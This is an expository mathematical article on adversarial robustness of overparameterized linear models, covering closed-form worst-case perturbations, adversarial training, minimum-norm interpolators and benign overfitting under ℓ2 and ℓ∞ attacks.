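# Adversarial training of overparameterized linear models and robust interpolation

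## Linear models with more weights than data, and attacks on their inputs

A linear model predicts an output by multiplying each feature of an input by a weight and adding up the products. For an input x with p features and a weight vector β, the prediction is x·β. In regression, x·β estimates a numerical output. In two-class classification, the labels are +1 and −1, and the sign of x·β gives the predicted label. Training means choosing β using n examples (x_1, y_1), …, (x_n, y_n).

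A model is overparameterized when it has more weights (p) than training examples (n). Such a model can usually fit its training data exactly, including the noise, which statisticians traditionally took as a sign that it would predict badly on new data. Yet large neural networks often predict well despite fitting their data exactly. To understand why, theorists have returned to linear models, where they can calculate what happens. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) reproduced several features of the neural-network behaviour using only least squares.

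In linear models, as in neural networks, someone who knows the weights can change the prediction a great deal by altering the input slightly in the most harmful direction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed this with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on images of handwritten 3s and 7s. Shifting every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the worst direction raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The usual defence is adversarial training, which fits the model to inputs altered in the worst allowed way. An overparameterized model can fit the training data exactly in many ways, and these fits can differ enormously in how much such changes harm their predictions.

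### Many exact fits

Let X be the n × p matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and let y be the vector of outputs. A weight vector β fits every example exactly when it solves Xβ = y, a system of n equations in p unknowns. If p > n, the rows of X are generically linearly independent, in which case a solution exists for any outputs, even random ones. The vectors v with Xv = 0 then form a subspace of dimension p − n, and adding any of them to a solution gives another solution, so the exact fits form an affine space of dimension p − n. They all give the same predictions on the training inputs but can differ on other inputs.

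In regression, a weight vector β that fits every training example exactly is called an interpolator. Take a single training example with x = (1, 2) and y = 5. The weights (1, 2), (5, 0), (0, 2.5) and (−95, 50) all fit it exactly. But raising the first feature by 0.1 lowers the prediction by 9.5 with the weights (−95, 50), while it raises the prediction by only 0.1 with the weights (1, 2).

One natural choice among the weight vectors that fit the data exactly is the minimum-norm interpolator, the one with the smallest norm. Which vector this is depends on the norm. In the ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length, the smallest solution in the example is (1, 2), with norm √5, about 2.24. In the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, it is (0, 2.5), with norm 2.5, compared with 3 for (1, 2). Minimizing the ℓ2 norm tends to spread the weight over many features, while minimizing the ℓ1 norm tends to concentrate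 it on a few. The minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolator has an explicit formula, β = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

In classification, an interpolator is any β that gets every training label right, meaning y_i x_i·β > 0 for all i. This is a weaker condition than Xβ = y. Data are linearly separable if such a β exists. If the rows of X are linearly independent, the data are separable because Xβ = y has a solution, and with labels ±1 that solution gives y_i x_i·β = 1 for every i. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) uses this argument to show that data with p much larger than n are separable with high probability.

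Multiplying β by a positive constant leaves every predicted label unchanged, so only the direction of β matters for classification. We compare separating directions by their margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point. In the ℓ2 norm, the distance from x_i to the boundary is |x_i·β| / ‖β‖₂, so the margin of a separator is the smallest value of y_i x_i·β / ‖β‖₂ over the training set. The separator with the largest ℓ2 margin is the classical support vector machine. Minimizing ‖β‖₂ subject to y_i x_i·β ≥ 1 for every i also finds this separator. The minimum-norm interpolator solves a similar problem, with equations in place of the inequalities.

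### What ordinary gradient descent selects

Practitioners rarely optimize explicitly for the smallest norm or the largest margin. They run gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest, and they stop when the loss is low. When many choices of weights fit the data equally well, gradient descent still tends toward particular ones, and this tendency is called its implicit bias.

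For least squares, gradient descent that starts from β = 0 with a small enough step converges to the minimum ℓ2-norm interpolator, which Hastie and colleagues give as a standard fact. Each step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to β, so the weights stay in the span of those inputs, which contains only one interpolator, the one with the smallest norm. *Fit without fear* (2021) extends the guarantee to stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a sample of the data. The starting point matters because a component of the initial weights that is orthogonal to all the training inputs has no effect on the training loss, so gradient descent never removes it.

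Logistic regression replaces the squared error with the loss log(1 + exp(−y x·β)), which falls steadily as the score y x·β rises. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when gradient descent minimizes this loss on separable data, the weights grow without bound, roughly like the logarithm of the number of steps t, while their direction approaches the maximum ℓ2-margin separator. The starting point does not affect the limiting direction, because the weights eventually become much larger than their initial values. The direction maximizes the margin because the loss has an exponential tail. Once the weights are large, the points nearest the boundary contribute almost all of the gradient, and those points determine the largest margin.

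The direction converges very slowly. For almost every dataset, its distance from the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, whereas the loss falls like 1/t. A classifier can thus have a tiny training loss and still be some way from the largest margin. Soudry and colleagues also stress that the bias is specific to gradient descent, and that an adaptive optimiser such as Adam would have a different one.

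### The worst perturbation in closed form

An attack adds a perturbation Δx to the input, subject to ‖Δx‖ ≤ δ. The attack norm ‖·‖ measures the size of the perturbation, and the budget δ is the largest size allowed. With the ℓ2 norm, the budget limits the perturbation's overall length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry, so under it the attacker can change every feature by up to δ at once.

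A linear prediction changes from x·β to x·β + Δx·β, so everything depends on how large Δx·β can be. The dual norm answers this for a perturbation of unit size:

‖β‖_* = the maximum of |β·u| over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1.

By scaling, |Δx·β| ≤ ‖Δx‖ ‖β‖_* ≤ δ‖β‖_*. For ℓp norms this is Hölder's inequality. Under an ℓ∞ attack each |Δx_j| is at most δ, so |Δx·β| ≤ δ Σ_j |β_j| = δ‖β‖_1, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1. Under an ℓ2 attack Hölder's inequality reduces to Cauchy–Schwarz, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

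An attacker can reach the bound δ‖β‖_*, so it is the worst-case change in the prediction. For ℓ∞, the perturbation Δx = δ sign(β) moves every feature by δ in the direction of its weight's sign and changes the prediction by exactly δ‖β‖₁. For ℓ2, the perturbation δβ/‖β‖₂ points along the weights and changes the prediction by exactly δ‖β‖₂. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) gives the corresponding construction for the other ℓp norms. Reversing the sign of the perturbation reverses the change, and smaller perturbations give smaller changes, so the attacker can shift the prediction by any amount between −δ‖β‖_* and +δ‖β‖_*.

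The attacked losses now follow quickly. In regression let r = y − x·β be the error before the attack. The attacker makes the error larger by shifting the prediction further away from y, on whichever side it already lies, and the largest possible absolute error is |r| + δ‖β‖_*. Squaring gives

max over ‖Δx‖ ≤ δ of (y − (x + Δx)·β)² = (|y − x·β| + δ‖β‖_*)².

In classification the loss is a decreasing function ℓ of the score y x·β, so the attacker wants the score as low as possible. Since y is +1 or −1, the lowest score within reach is y x·β − δ‖β‖_*, and the attacked loss is

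ℓ(y x·β − δ‖β‖_*).

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, derive both formulas from one theorem. If the loss is a convex function of the prediction, it is always largest at one of the two ends of the attacker's range, so it is enough to compare the two ends.

If β = (3, 4) and δ = 0.1, the ℓ2 norm of β is 5, so an ℓ2 attack can move the prediction by up to 0.5. The perturbation 0.1 × (3/5, 4/5) = (0.06, 0.08) does this, since 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5. The ℓ1 norm of β is 7, so an ℓ∞ attack can move the prediction by up to 0.7, using the perturbation (0.1, 0.1). The ℓ∞ attack is stronger partly because the same δ allows longer perturbations. The Euclidean length of (0.1, 0.1) is about 0.14, which exceeds the ℓ2 limit of 0.1.

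For the regression example x = (1, 1), y = 6, these weights give a prediction of 7 and a squared error of 1. The ℓ2 attack raises the error to 1.5² = 2.25, and the ℓ∞ attack raises it to 1.7² = 2.89. In classification, the choice of attack can determine the predicted label. The point x = (0.2, 0) with label +1 has a score of 0.6. The ℓ2 attack subtracts 0.5, leaving a score of 0.1, so the point is still classified correctly. The ℓ∞ attack subtracts 0.7, which makes the score −0.1 and the classification wrong.

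The margin of a separator in the attack norm is the smallest distance, measured in that norm, from any training point to the boundary. An attack of size δ can push a correctly classified point x onto the boundary once δ‖β‖_* equals the point's score, so the distance from x to the boundary is |x·β| / ‖β‖_*. For the point above, this distance is 0.6/5 = 0.12 in ℓ2, which is more than the budget, and 0.6/7 ≈ 0.086 in ℓ∞, which is less. The ℓ∞ distance uses the ℓ1 norm of the weights because ℓ1 is the dual norm of ℓ∞.

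The attacked losses resemble ordinary losses with a penalty on large weights, but the penalty enters differently. Goodfellow and colleagues, who wrote down the ℓ∞ formula for logistic regression, pointed out that the ℓ1 norm appears inside the loss, whereas an ordinary ℓ1 penalty is added to it. When the model classifies a point correctly by a large margin, the loss is nearly flat, so the term δ‖β‖₁ barely increases it. A separate penalty would still grow with the weights, however good the fit.

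### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training minimises the average attacked loss over the training set. Written out for a loss L, it is a min-max problem:

minimise over β the average over i of [ max over ‖Δx_i‖ ≤ δ of L((x_i + Δx_i)·β, y_i) ].

The inner maximisation is the attack, with a separate perturbation for each example, and the outer minimisation is the training. Problems of this form have a long history in robust optimisation. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used it as the framework for training robust neural networks in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For these networks, the inner problem is not concave and the outer problem is not convex, so in general neither the attack nor the training is guaranteed to find the best solution. They restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found very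 similar losses every time. This is evidence that the attack was close to the worst case, though it does not rule out a rare, much worse perturbation.

Both difficulties disappear with a linear model. The closed form solves the inner problem exactly, and the outer problem is convex whenever L is convex in the prediction, as the squared and logistic losses are. For any fixed perturbations, the prediction is linear in β, so the loss is convex in β. The attacked loss is the maximum of these functions over all allowed perturbations, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. Convexity also follows from the regression formula, because |y − x·β| and δ‖β‖_* are both convex and non-negative. Their sum is therefore convex and non-negative, and squaring such a function keeps it convex.

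Because the regression formula is convex, any local minimum is a global one, and Ribeiro and Schön could minimize it with a general-purpose convex solver. They also show that the formula is exact only because the model is linear. For a nonlinear model, replacing ‖β‖_* with the model's Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which its output can change with its input, gives only an upper bound on the attacked error.

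In *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026) consider an attacker who has one budget for the whole dataset and can use more of it on some examples than on others. The loss has the same closed form as in adversarially trained regression, except that each example has its own budget t_i in place of δ, and the attacker chooses the t_i that maximize the loss. Adversarial training is the limiting case in which no example's budget may exceed δ.

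### A minimum reached and a minimum only approached

In regression, unlike in classification, a best β always exists. Without an attack, every interpolator brings the squared loss to its minimum of zero. With a positive budget δ, the attacked loss is at least δ²‖β‖_*², so it grows without bound as the weights grow, and its minimum lies at a finite β. An interpolator has no error before the attack, so its attacked loss is exactly δ²‖β‖_*², and the interpolator with the smallest dual norm has the lowest attacked loss. A weight vector that fits the data imperfectly might have an even lower loss, but Ribeiro and colleagues proved that none does when the budget is small enough.

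In classification on separable data, by contrast, no finite β minimizes the logistic loss, because the loss is always positive but can be made arbitrarily close to zero. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) explains that if β separates the data, multiplying it by an ever larger constant drives every score to infinity and the loss towards its infimum of zero.

An attack does not change this as long as its budget δ is smaller than γ, the largest margin that any separator achieves in the attack norm. A separator with this margin has an attacked score of at least (γ − δ)‖β‖_* on every example, which again grows without bound as the weights do. Such a separator is a robust interpolator, since it labels every training example correctly under every perturbation within the budget. In *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Li, Fang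 and colleagues (2019) studied the exponential loss exp(−y x·β), a close relative of the logistic loss. They showed that when δ is below γ, the attacked loss has infimum zero and no finite minimiser. When δ is above γ, no separator withstands every attack, and the attacked loss has a unique finite minimiser, which is also the solution of ordinary training with a suitable penalty on the dual norm.

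When the attack budget is below γ, minimizing the objective does not determine a direction for the weights. Take one training point x = (1, 2) with label +1, under an ℓ∞ attack with δ = 0.1. The weights (c, 0) have an attacked score of 0.9c, and the weights (0, c) have an attacked score of 1.9c. The second direction has the lower loss for any given c > 0, but the loss tends to zero as c grows along both directions, and along every other direction that classifies the point correctly under attack. The direction that training approaches depends on the path the weights take to infinity, and therefore on the algorithm. Feng and Paudice (2026) proved in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* that, under ℓ∞ attacks, gradient descent with any constant step size converges in direction to a separator that depends on the budget.

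## How the size of the weights sets the damage an attack can do

The closed form for the attacked squared error holds on new inputs as well as on training inputs, whatever algorithm chose the weights. Let e = y − x·β be the error on a new example before the attack. The standard risk is R = E[e²], the expected squared error on new data. The adversarial risk is the expected squared error when an attacker perturbs every new input in the worst way within the budget:

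R_adv = E[(|e| + δ‖β‖_*)²] = R + 2δ‖β‖_* E|e| + δ²‖β‖_*².

### Two bounds on the adversarial risk

Apart from the average absolute error E|e|, the right-hand side depends only on the standard risk, the budget and the dual norm of the weights. E|e| cannot be negative, and by Jensen's inequality it cannot exceed √R. Substituting these two extremes, Ribeiro and Schön obtain

R + δ²‖β‖_*² ≤ R_adv ≤ (√R + δ‖β‖_*)².

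Because (a + b)² is at most 2(a² + b²), the upper bound is at most twice the lower one. R and ‖β‖_* therefore determine the adversarial risk to within a factor of two. If the errors are Gaussian with mean zero, E|e| = √(2/π)√R ≈ 0.80√R, so the adversarial risk is closer to the upper bound.

The upper bound is exact when the attacker has one budget for the whole dataset. Stefansson and colleagues show that if this budget limits the root mean square of the perturbation sizes to δ, the worst-case mean squared error is exactly (root mean squared error + δ‖β‖_*)². The attacker does the most damage by making the largest perturbations where the model's errors are already largest.

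An accurate model can still be fragile if δ‖β‖_* is large. When R = 0.01 and δ‖β‖_* = 1, the bounds put the adversarial risk between 1.01 and 1.21, and making the model more accurate would hardly change it. Ribeiro and Schön point out that if the standard risk stays small while the number of features grows, the adversarial risk goes to infinity exactly when δ‖β‖_* does. This is the reason to study how the norm of the weights changes as features are added.

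### Adding features shrinks the ℓ2 norm

The simplest case has isotropic features, meaning that they have mean zero and variance one and are uncorrelated. The outputs follow y = x·β₀ + noise, where the true weights β₀ have ℓ2 norm r and the noise has variance σ². The model is the minimum ℓ2-norm interpolator. Let n and p grow together with the ratio g = p/n fixed above 1. Ribeiro and Schön take the following limits from Hastie and colleagues:

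‖β‖₂² → r²/g + σ²/(g − 1),

R → r²(1 − 1/g) + σ²/(g − 1) + σ².

The first term of the norm comes from the signal. Without noise, the minimum-norm interpolator is the projection of β₀ onto the span of the training inputs. That span has n of the p dimensions, and projecting onto a random n-dimensional subspace keeps on average n/p = 1/g of the squared length. The second term comes from fitting the noise, and it diverges as g falls to 1. Hastie and colleagues explain that it shrinks as g grows because a fit with more columns can spread the same outputs over more weights.

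For r = 1 and σ² = 0.2, the limits give the values below. The last column is for Gaussian features and noise, which make the errors Gaussian and allow an exact calculation.

| g = p/n | Squared ℓ2 norm | Standard risk | Adversarial risk, ℓ2 attack with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.91 | 2.29 | 5.08 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 1.45 |
| All weights zero | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

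Between g = 1.1 and g = 2, the noise term in the norm falls from 2 to 0.2 as the model loses most of the weight that fit noise, and the standard and adversarial risks both fall. Between g = 2 and g = 10, most of the fall in the norm comes from the signal term, which drops from 0.5 to 0.1. Over this range, the standard risk rises while the adversarial risk keeps falling.

This second gain in robustness arises partly because the model predicts values close to zero for every input. With isotropic features, the mean squared prediction on new data equals ‖β‖₂², so the ℓ2 norm can shrink only if the predictions do. At g = 10 the predictions have a mean square of 0.12, against 1 for the signal they should match. A model with all weights zero gives the same prediction for every input, so no attack can affect it, and at δ = 0.5 it has lower adversarial risk than all three fits. Accuracy matters more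 when the attack budget is smaller, and at δ = 0.1 the adversarial risk is lower for g = 2 (1.03) than for g = 10 (1.18).

The norm and the standard risk also diverge as g approaches 1 from below, where the model has fewer weights than examples and ordinary least squares has a unique solution. The adversarial risk therefore peaks at g = 1 and then falls. This is the double descent known from the standard risk, in which error falls a second time once the model can fit its data exactly. Ribeiro and Schön simulated it with n = 300, r² = 2 and σ² = 1, and the measured ℓ2 adversarial risk closely followed the bounds. With δ = 2, the adversarial risk kept falling as they added features, and overparameterized models could do better under attack than underparameterized ones, although their standard risk was no better.

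That last comparison is less encouraging than it looks. Adding the two limits gives

R + ‖β‖₂² → r² + σ² + 2σ²/(g − 1),

which is always more than r² + σ², the risk of the all-zero model. For any ℓ2 budget of 1 or more, the lower bound on the adversarial risk is at least as large as this sum, so the all-zero model withstands attack better than the minimum-norm interpolator at every g above 1. In the simulation with δ = 2, the descent at large g is an approach to the all-zero model's risk from above. A budget of 1 is also a severe attack here, even though a typical input has length √p. A perturbation of length 1 along β₀ changes the true signal by r, a full standard deviation.

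The models so far were trained without an attack. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) derived exact asymptotic formulas for adversarially trained models and found that their standard risk still shows double descent, and that the position of the peak depends on the training budget. According to *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026), this line of work also found that overparameterized models stop attaining the lowest adversarial risk as attacks get stronger, an effect known in that work as the curse of overparameterization.

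### Why the ℓ1 norm does not shrink with it

Under an ℓ∞ attack the relevant norm is ℓ1, and for any vector with p entries

‖β‖₂ ≤ ‖β‖₁ ≤ √p ‖β‖₂.

The ℓ1 norm equals the ℓ2 norm when only one weight is nonzero, and is √p times as large when all p weights have the same magnitude. Minimizing the ℓ2 norm spreads the weight across many coordinates, so the solution's ℓ1 norm is near the upper end of this range. For example, a vector pointing in a random direction has an ℓ1 norm of about √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times the maximum, √p ‖β‖₂.

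At large g, the isotropic limit makes ‖β‖₂ roughly √(n(r² + σ²)/p). Multiplying by 0.80√p cancels the p and leaves

‖β‖₁ ≈ 0.80 √(n(r² + σ²)).

Adding features makes each weight smaller but increases the number of weights, and these two effects nearly cancel in the ℓ1 norm. With n = 100, r = 1, σ² = 0.2 and true weights in a random direction, raising g from 2 to 10 lowers the ℓ2 norm from 0.84 to 0.35, but the ℓ1 norm only from about 9.4 to 8.8. The largest shift an attack can cause therefore falls by more than half for ℓ2 attacks but barely changes for ℓ∞ attacks.

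Ribeiro and Schön reached this conclusion partly by experiment. They projected a fixed vector of length r onto random n-dimensional subspaces and conjectured that the expected ℓ1 norm of the projection is c√n r, with c about 0.8 and no dependence on p. The equality cannot be exact when p is close to n, because at p = n the projection leaves the vector unchanged, and a vector with one nonzero entry has an ℓ1 norm of r, far below 0.8√n r. When p is many times n, the projection points in a nearly random direction, and one would expect c to be √(2/π). Zhang and Louis (2025) later proved in *Closed-form ℓ_r norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression* that, for Gaussian features with p proportional to n, the ℓ1 norm of the minimum ℓ2-norm interpolator grows like √n with high probability.

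How much this matters depends on whether another exact fit would do better. Suppose there is no noise, n = 100 and p = 1000, and the output equals the first feature. The true weights fit the data exactly and have norm 1 in both ℓ1 and ℓ2. The minimum ℓ2-norm interpolator has an ℓ2 norm of about 0.32 and an ℓ1 norm of about 7.7. With δ = 0.1, an ℓ2 attack moves its predictions by 0.03 and an ℓ∞ attack moves them by 0.77, while either attack moves the predictions of the true weights by 0.1. So the exact fit that is safest against ℓ2 attacks is nearly eight times as exposed to ℓ∞ attacks as the true weights. It is also far less accurate, with a standard risk of about 0.9 instead of 0.

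Ribeiro and colleagues bound the gap √R_adv − √R for this mismatched case, a minimum ℓ2-norm fit under an ℓ∞ attack. The bound has a factor of √p that is absent when the minimized norm is dual to the attack norm, and they attribute the vulnerability to this factor. An upper bound alone cannot show that a model is vulnerable, but here the weights are so spread out that the inequality behind the factor, ‖β‖₁ ≤ √p ‖β‖₂, is nearly an equality.

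### When more features make the model weaker

The ℓ∞ damage described so far does not shrink, but whether it grows depends on the scale of the features. If every feature is divided by η, a model with weights η times as large makes the same predictions and has the same standard risk. But its norm is also η times as large, so an attack with the same budget shifts the prediction η times as far. Ribeiro and Schön note that this is equivalent to leaving the features alone and multiplying the budget by η.

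Dividing the inputs by √p keeps their typical length constant as features are added. Dividing by √(log p) instead keeps the typical size of their largest entry roughly constant, provided the features have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Under the √p scaling with isotropic features, the squared ℓ2 norm of the weights falls towards n(r² + σ²) as p grows, while their ℓ1 norm grows like √p. Adding features therefore makes the same model more robust to ℓ2 attacks and less robust to ℓ∞ attacks. The limit of the squared ℓ2 norm increases with n, so more training data makes ℓ2 attacks more damaging under this scaling.

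On isotropic data, the standard risk of a heavily overparameterized model approaches that of predicting zero, so there may be little reason to use one. Ribeiro and Schön therefore turned to data on which adding features improves accuracy. Each input is x = Wz + u, where z is a hidden vector with d = 20 entries and u is independent noise of variance one in every feature. The output is a linear function of z plus noise of variance 0.1. Hastie and colleagues, who studied the same kind of model, explain that each new feature carries more information about z, so with many features the regression behaves almost as if z were its input.

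The experiment used 200 training examples, minimum ℓ2-norm fits and δ = 0.1, with ten repetitions. As features were added past the point of exact fit, the standard risk kept falling and ended well below that of any smaller model. The ℓ2 adversarial risk also kept falling, whether the features were divided by √p or by √(log p). Shrinking predictions don't explain this, because the features are correlated through z and many small weights can add up to a full-size prediction. The ℓ∞ adversarial risk grew linearly with the number of features under the √p scaling, as the term δ²‖β‖₁² suggests, but stayed roughly flat under the √(log p) scaling.

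The linear growth looks less surprising given how large the budget is relative to the features. In this model a feature has a variance of about 2 before scaling, so dividing by √p gives it a typical size of √(2/p). At p = 200, where the model first fits the data exactly, that is 0.1, the same as the budget. Features shrink further as p grows, so throughout the overparameterized range the attacker could change every feature by more than its typical size. Under the √(log p) scaling, a typical feature at p = 200 is about 0.6, six times the budget.

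### Weak features and a budget that shrinks with them

A smaller example, which Ribeiro and Schön adapted from a classification problem by Tsipras and colleagues, makes it possible to check the role of the budget by hand. The output y has mean zero and variance one. Each of the p features is a weak and noisy copy of it:

x_j = y/√p + noise of variance 1/p, for j = 1, …, p.

If every weight is 1/√p, the p copies of y/√p, each multiplied by its weight, add up to exactly y. The weighted sum of the noise terms has variance p × (1/p) × (1/p) = 1/p. The standard risk is therefore 1/p, close to the best possible value of 1/(p + 1). The ℓ2 norm of the weights is 1 for every p, but their ℓ1 norm is p × 1/√p = √p. By the two bounds, the ℓ∞ adversarial risk lies between 1/p + δ²p and (1/√p + δ√p)². As p grows, the standard risk goes to zero and the adversarial risk goes to infinity.

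With p = 10,000 and δ = 0.1, the standard risk is 0.0001. An ℓ∞ attack moves the prediction by 10, which is ten standard deviations of the output, and raises the risk to about 100. An ℓ2 attack with the same δ moves the prediction by 0.1 and raises the risk to about 0.01. Ribeiro and Schön saw a similar divergence when they replaced these hand-picked weights with a minimum-norm fit to training data.

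But a typical feature in this example has size √(2/p), which is 0.014 when p = 10,000, and the ℓ∞ attacker can change each feature by seven times that amount. Suppose instead that the budget shrinks in proportion to the size of the features, so that δ = a/√p for a constant a. The largest shift in the prediction is then δ√p = a for every p, and the adversarial risk lies between 1/p + a² and (1/√p + a)². The risk therefore tends to a² as p grows, instead of blowing up.

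The damage here comes from the data, and again not from spreading out the weights. To reproduce y without shrinking it, the weights must sum to √p, so their ℓ1 norm is at least √p however they are arranged. Putting all the weight on one feature would leave the ℓ1 norm at √p and raise the standard risk to 1. Adding a/√p to every feature gives exactly the input that an output of y + a would produce with the same noise, so no model could distinguish the two. With δ fixed at 0.1, the attacker can imitate outputs further from the truth as p grows.

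Ribeiro and Schön conclude that the most extreme results usually come from pairing an ℓ∞ attack with a budget proportional to the ℓ2 norm of the input. They find this pairing, often implicit, in influential examples, including those of Tsipras et al. and Goodfellow et al.

A fixed budget per feature is still reasonable when new features have the same scale as the old ones, as pixels do when an image gains resolution. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) analyzes such a case, a single linear unit with p inputs and random initial weights of variance 1/p. The weights have an average size of about 1/√p, so changing every input by δ can shift the output by about δ√p. The damage grows even though the features don't shrink, because the ℓ2 norm of these weights stays near 1. The ℓ2 norm of the minimum-norm interpolator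 on isotropic features instead falls like 1/√p, which cancels the growth.

A perturbation that changes each of p features by δ has an ℓ2 length of δ√p, so an ℓ2 attack is comparable to an ℓ∞ attack when its budget is √p times as large. With budgets matched this way and weights that point in a nearly random direction, the ℓ∞ attack shifts the prediction by about 0.80 times as much as the ℓ2 attack, for any number of features. Much of the contrast between the two attacks in these examples therefore comes from giving both the same numerical budget while p grows.

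## What fitting noisy labels costs in robustness

On isotropic data, the minimum-norm interpolator becomes safe against ℓ2 attacks largely by predicting values close to zero. On other data, a model that fits noisy outputs exactly can still predict almost as well as the true weights, and its standard risk approaches the lowest possible value as n grows. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. The robustness of such a fit depends on how large its weights must be to reproduce the noise.

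### Where the noise goes

Whether overfitting is benign depends on how the inputs vary. The covariance matrix Σ = E[xxᵀ] has p perpendicular eigenvectors, and its eigenvalues λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … are the variances of the inputs along them. Suppose one direction is strong, with variance 1, and m others are weak, with variance T/m each, so the weak variances sum to T. The output is the strong feature plus noise of variance σ², so the true weights β₀ are 1 on the strong feature and 0 on the rest.

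If m is much larger than n, the weak parts of different training inputs are nearly perpendicular. The minimum-norm interpolator can therefore fit the noise in one training label with almost no effect on its predictions for the other training inputs. The weak part of a new input is also nearly perpendicular to all the training inputs, so fitting the noise hardly changes the prediction for that input.

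The formula β = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y gives the sizes. Let z hold the n training values of the strong feature. Then XXᵀ is close to zzᵀ + T·I, where I is the identity matrix. The weight on the strong feature comes out near n/(n + T), slightly below its true value of 1, and the weak weights have a total squared length of about nσ²/T. The excess risk, meaning the standard risk minus that of the true weights, is roughly

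σ²/n + σ²n/m + (T/n)².

The terms come from noise in the strong weight, noise in the weak weights, and shrinkage of the strong weight. They add up to about 0.004 when n = 100, m = 10,000, T = 1 and σ² = 0.2.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for a general covariance matrix. They use two effective ranks. Both measure how many directions share the variance that remains after setting aside the k strongest directions:

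r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1},

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …).

If q equal eigenvalues remain, both ranks equal q. If one of the remaining eigenvalues is much larger than the sum of the others, both ranks are close to 1. R_k is unrelated to the standard risk R. The critical index k* is the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n, and it marks where the strong directions end.

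Up to constant factors, the noise adds σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}) to the risk. The term k*/n is the usual error from estimating k* weights from n examples, and n/R_{k*} is the error from noise in the weak directions. In the example, k* = 1 and R_1 = m, which gives the first two terms above.

With the largest eigenvalue scaled to 1, Bartlett and colleagues call a sequence of covariance matrices benign when k*/n, n/R_{k*} and r_0/n all tend to zero. The condition on r_0, the total variance, is needed because too much variance in the weak directions makes the interpolator shrink the true weights. Isotropic features violate this condition because their r_0 is p, which exceeds n.

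The weak directions must therefore be numerous and similar in variance, yet have a small total variance. These conditions are restrictive for a fixed covariance in infinitely many dimensions, where eigenvalues proportional to i^(−a) (log(i + 1))^(−b) make overfitting benign only if a = 1 and b > 1. The conditions are easier to meet in finite dimensions. Even if the original eigenvalues decay exponentially, adding a small equal variance to all p directions makes overfitting benign, provided that p grows faster than n and the total added variance grows more slowly than n but is not exponentially small.

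These results concern the minimum ℓ2-norm interpolator. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the analysis to minimum ℓq-norm interpolators for other q > 1. For the ℓ1 norm, it finds that whether overfitting is benign can depend sharply on whether the data are Gaussian.

### The same fit under attack

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, study these fits under ℓ2 attacks. They measure error against the true value x·β₀ instead of the noisy output, so a perfect model has zero standard risk. The attacker perturbs the model's input, while the target stays at x·β₀.

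Their first theorem rests on four premises:

- Along the eigenvectors, the inputs have independent components with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.
- The average output for an input x is x·β₀, and β₀ has a finite norm. The true function is therefore robust, since an attack can shift its value by at most δ‖β₀‖₂.
- Overfitting is benign. Both k*/n and n/R_{k*} tend to zero, as does the error from shrinking or missing parts of the signal.
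- The noise is not too small. Its variance σ² is much larger than T/n, where T now stands for the sum of all eigenvalues after the first k*.

Under these assumptions, as n grows, the standard risk of the minimum-norm interpolator tends to zero, while its adversarial risk divided by δ² tends to infinity. For the true weights, this ratio equals ‖β₀‖₂².

Given the two-sided risk bound, the proof only needs a lower bound on the norm of β. Hao and Zhang show that the expected value of ‖β‖₂² is at least a constant times nσ²/T, the size of the weak weights in the example. The fourth premise makes nσ²/T diverge. This premise is easy to satisfy. If the strongest direction has a fixed variance and a fixed nonzero true weight, benign overfitting already makes T/n go to zero, so any constant noise variance is large enough.

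The example shows how quickly the two risks separate. The table keeps T = 1 and σ² = 0.2 and sets m = n².

| Training examples | Excess standard risk | Squared ℓ2 norm | Largest shift, ℓ2 attack with δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.004 | 21 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 201 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.00004 | 2,001 | 8.9 |
| True weights | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

With 100 examples, the weak weights have a length of about 4.5. A new input varies along their direction with a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the stored noise typically changes its prediction by about 0.045. An attacker can move the input by the full 0.2 allowed in that direction and change the prediction by 0.9, twenty times as much.

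The attack is small compared with the typical input length of 1.4, but it moves the input twenty standard deviations along a direction in which the data hardly vary. If the budget were measured in standard deviations along each direction, the attack could shift a prediction by at most δ times the standard deviation of the model's predictions. Benign overfitting keeps that standard deviation close to the true function's, so there would be no divergence. The theorem therefore matters most where an attacker can make changes that almost never occur in natural data.

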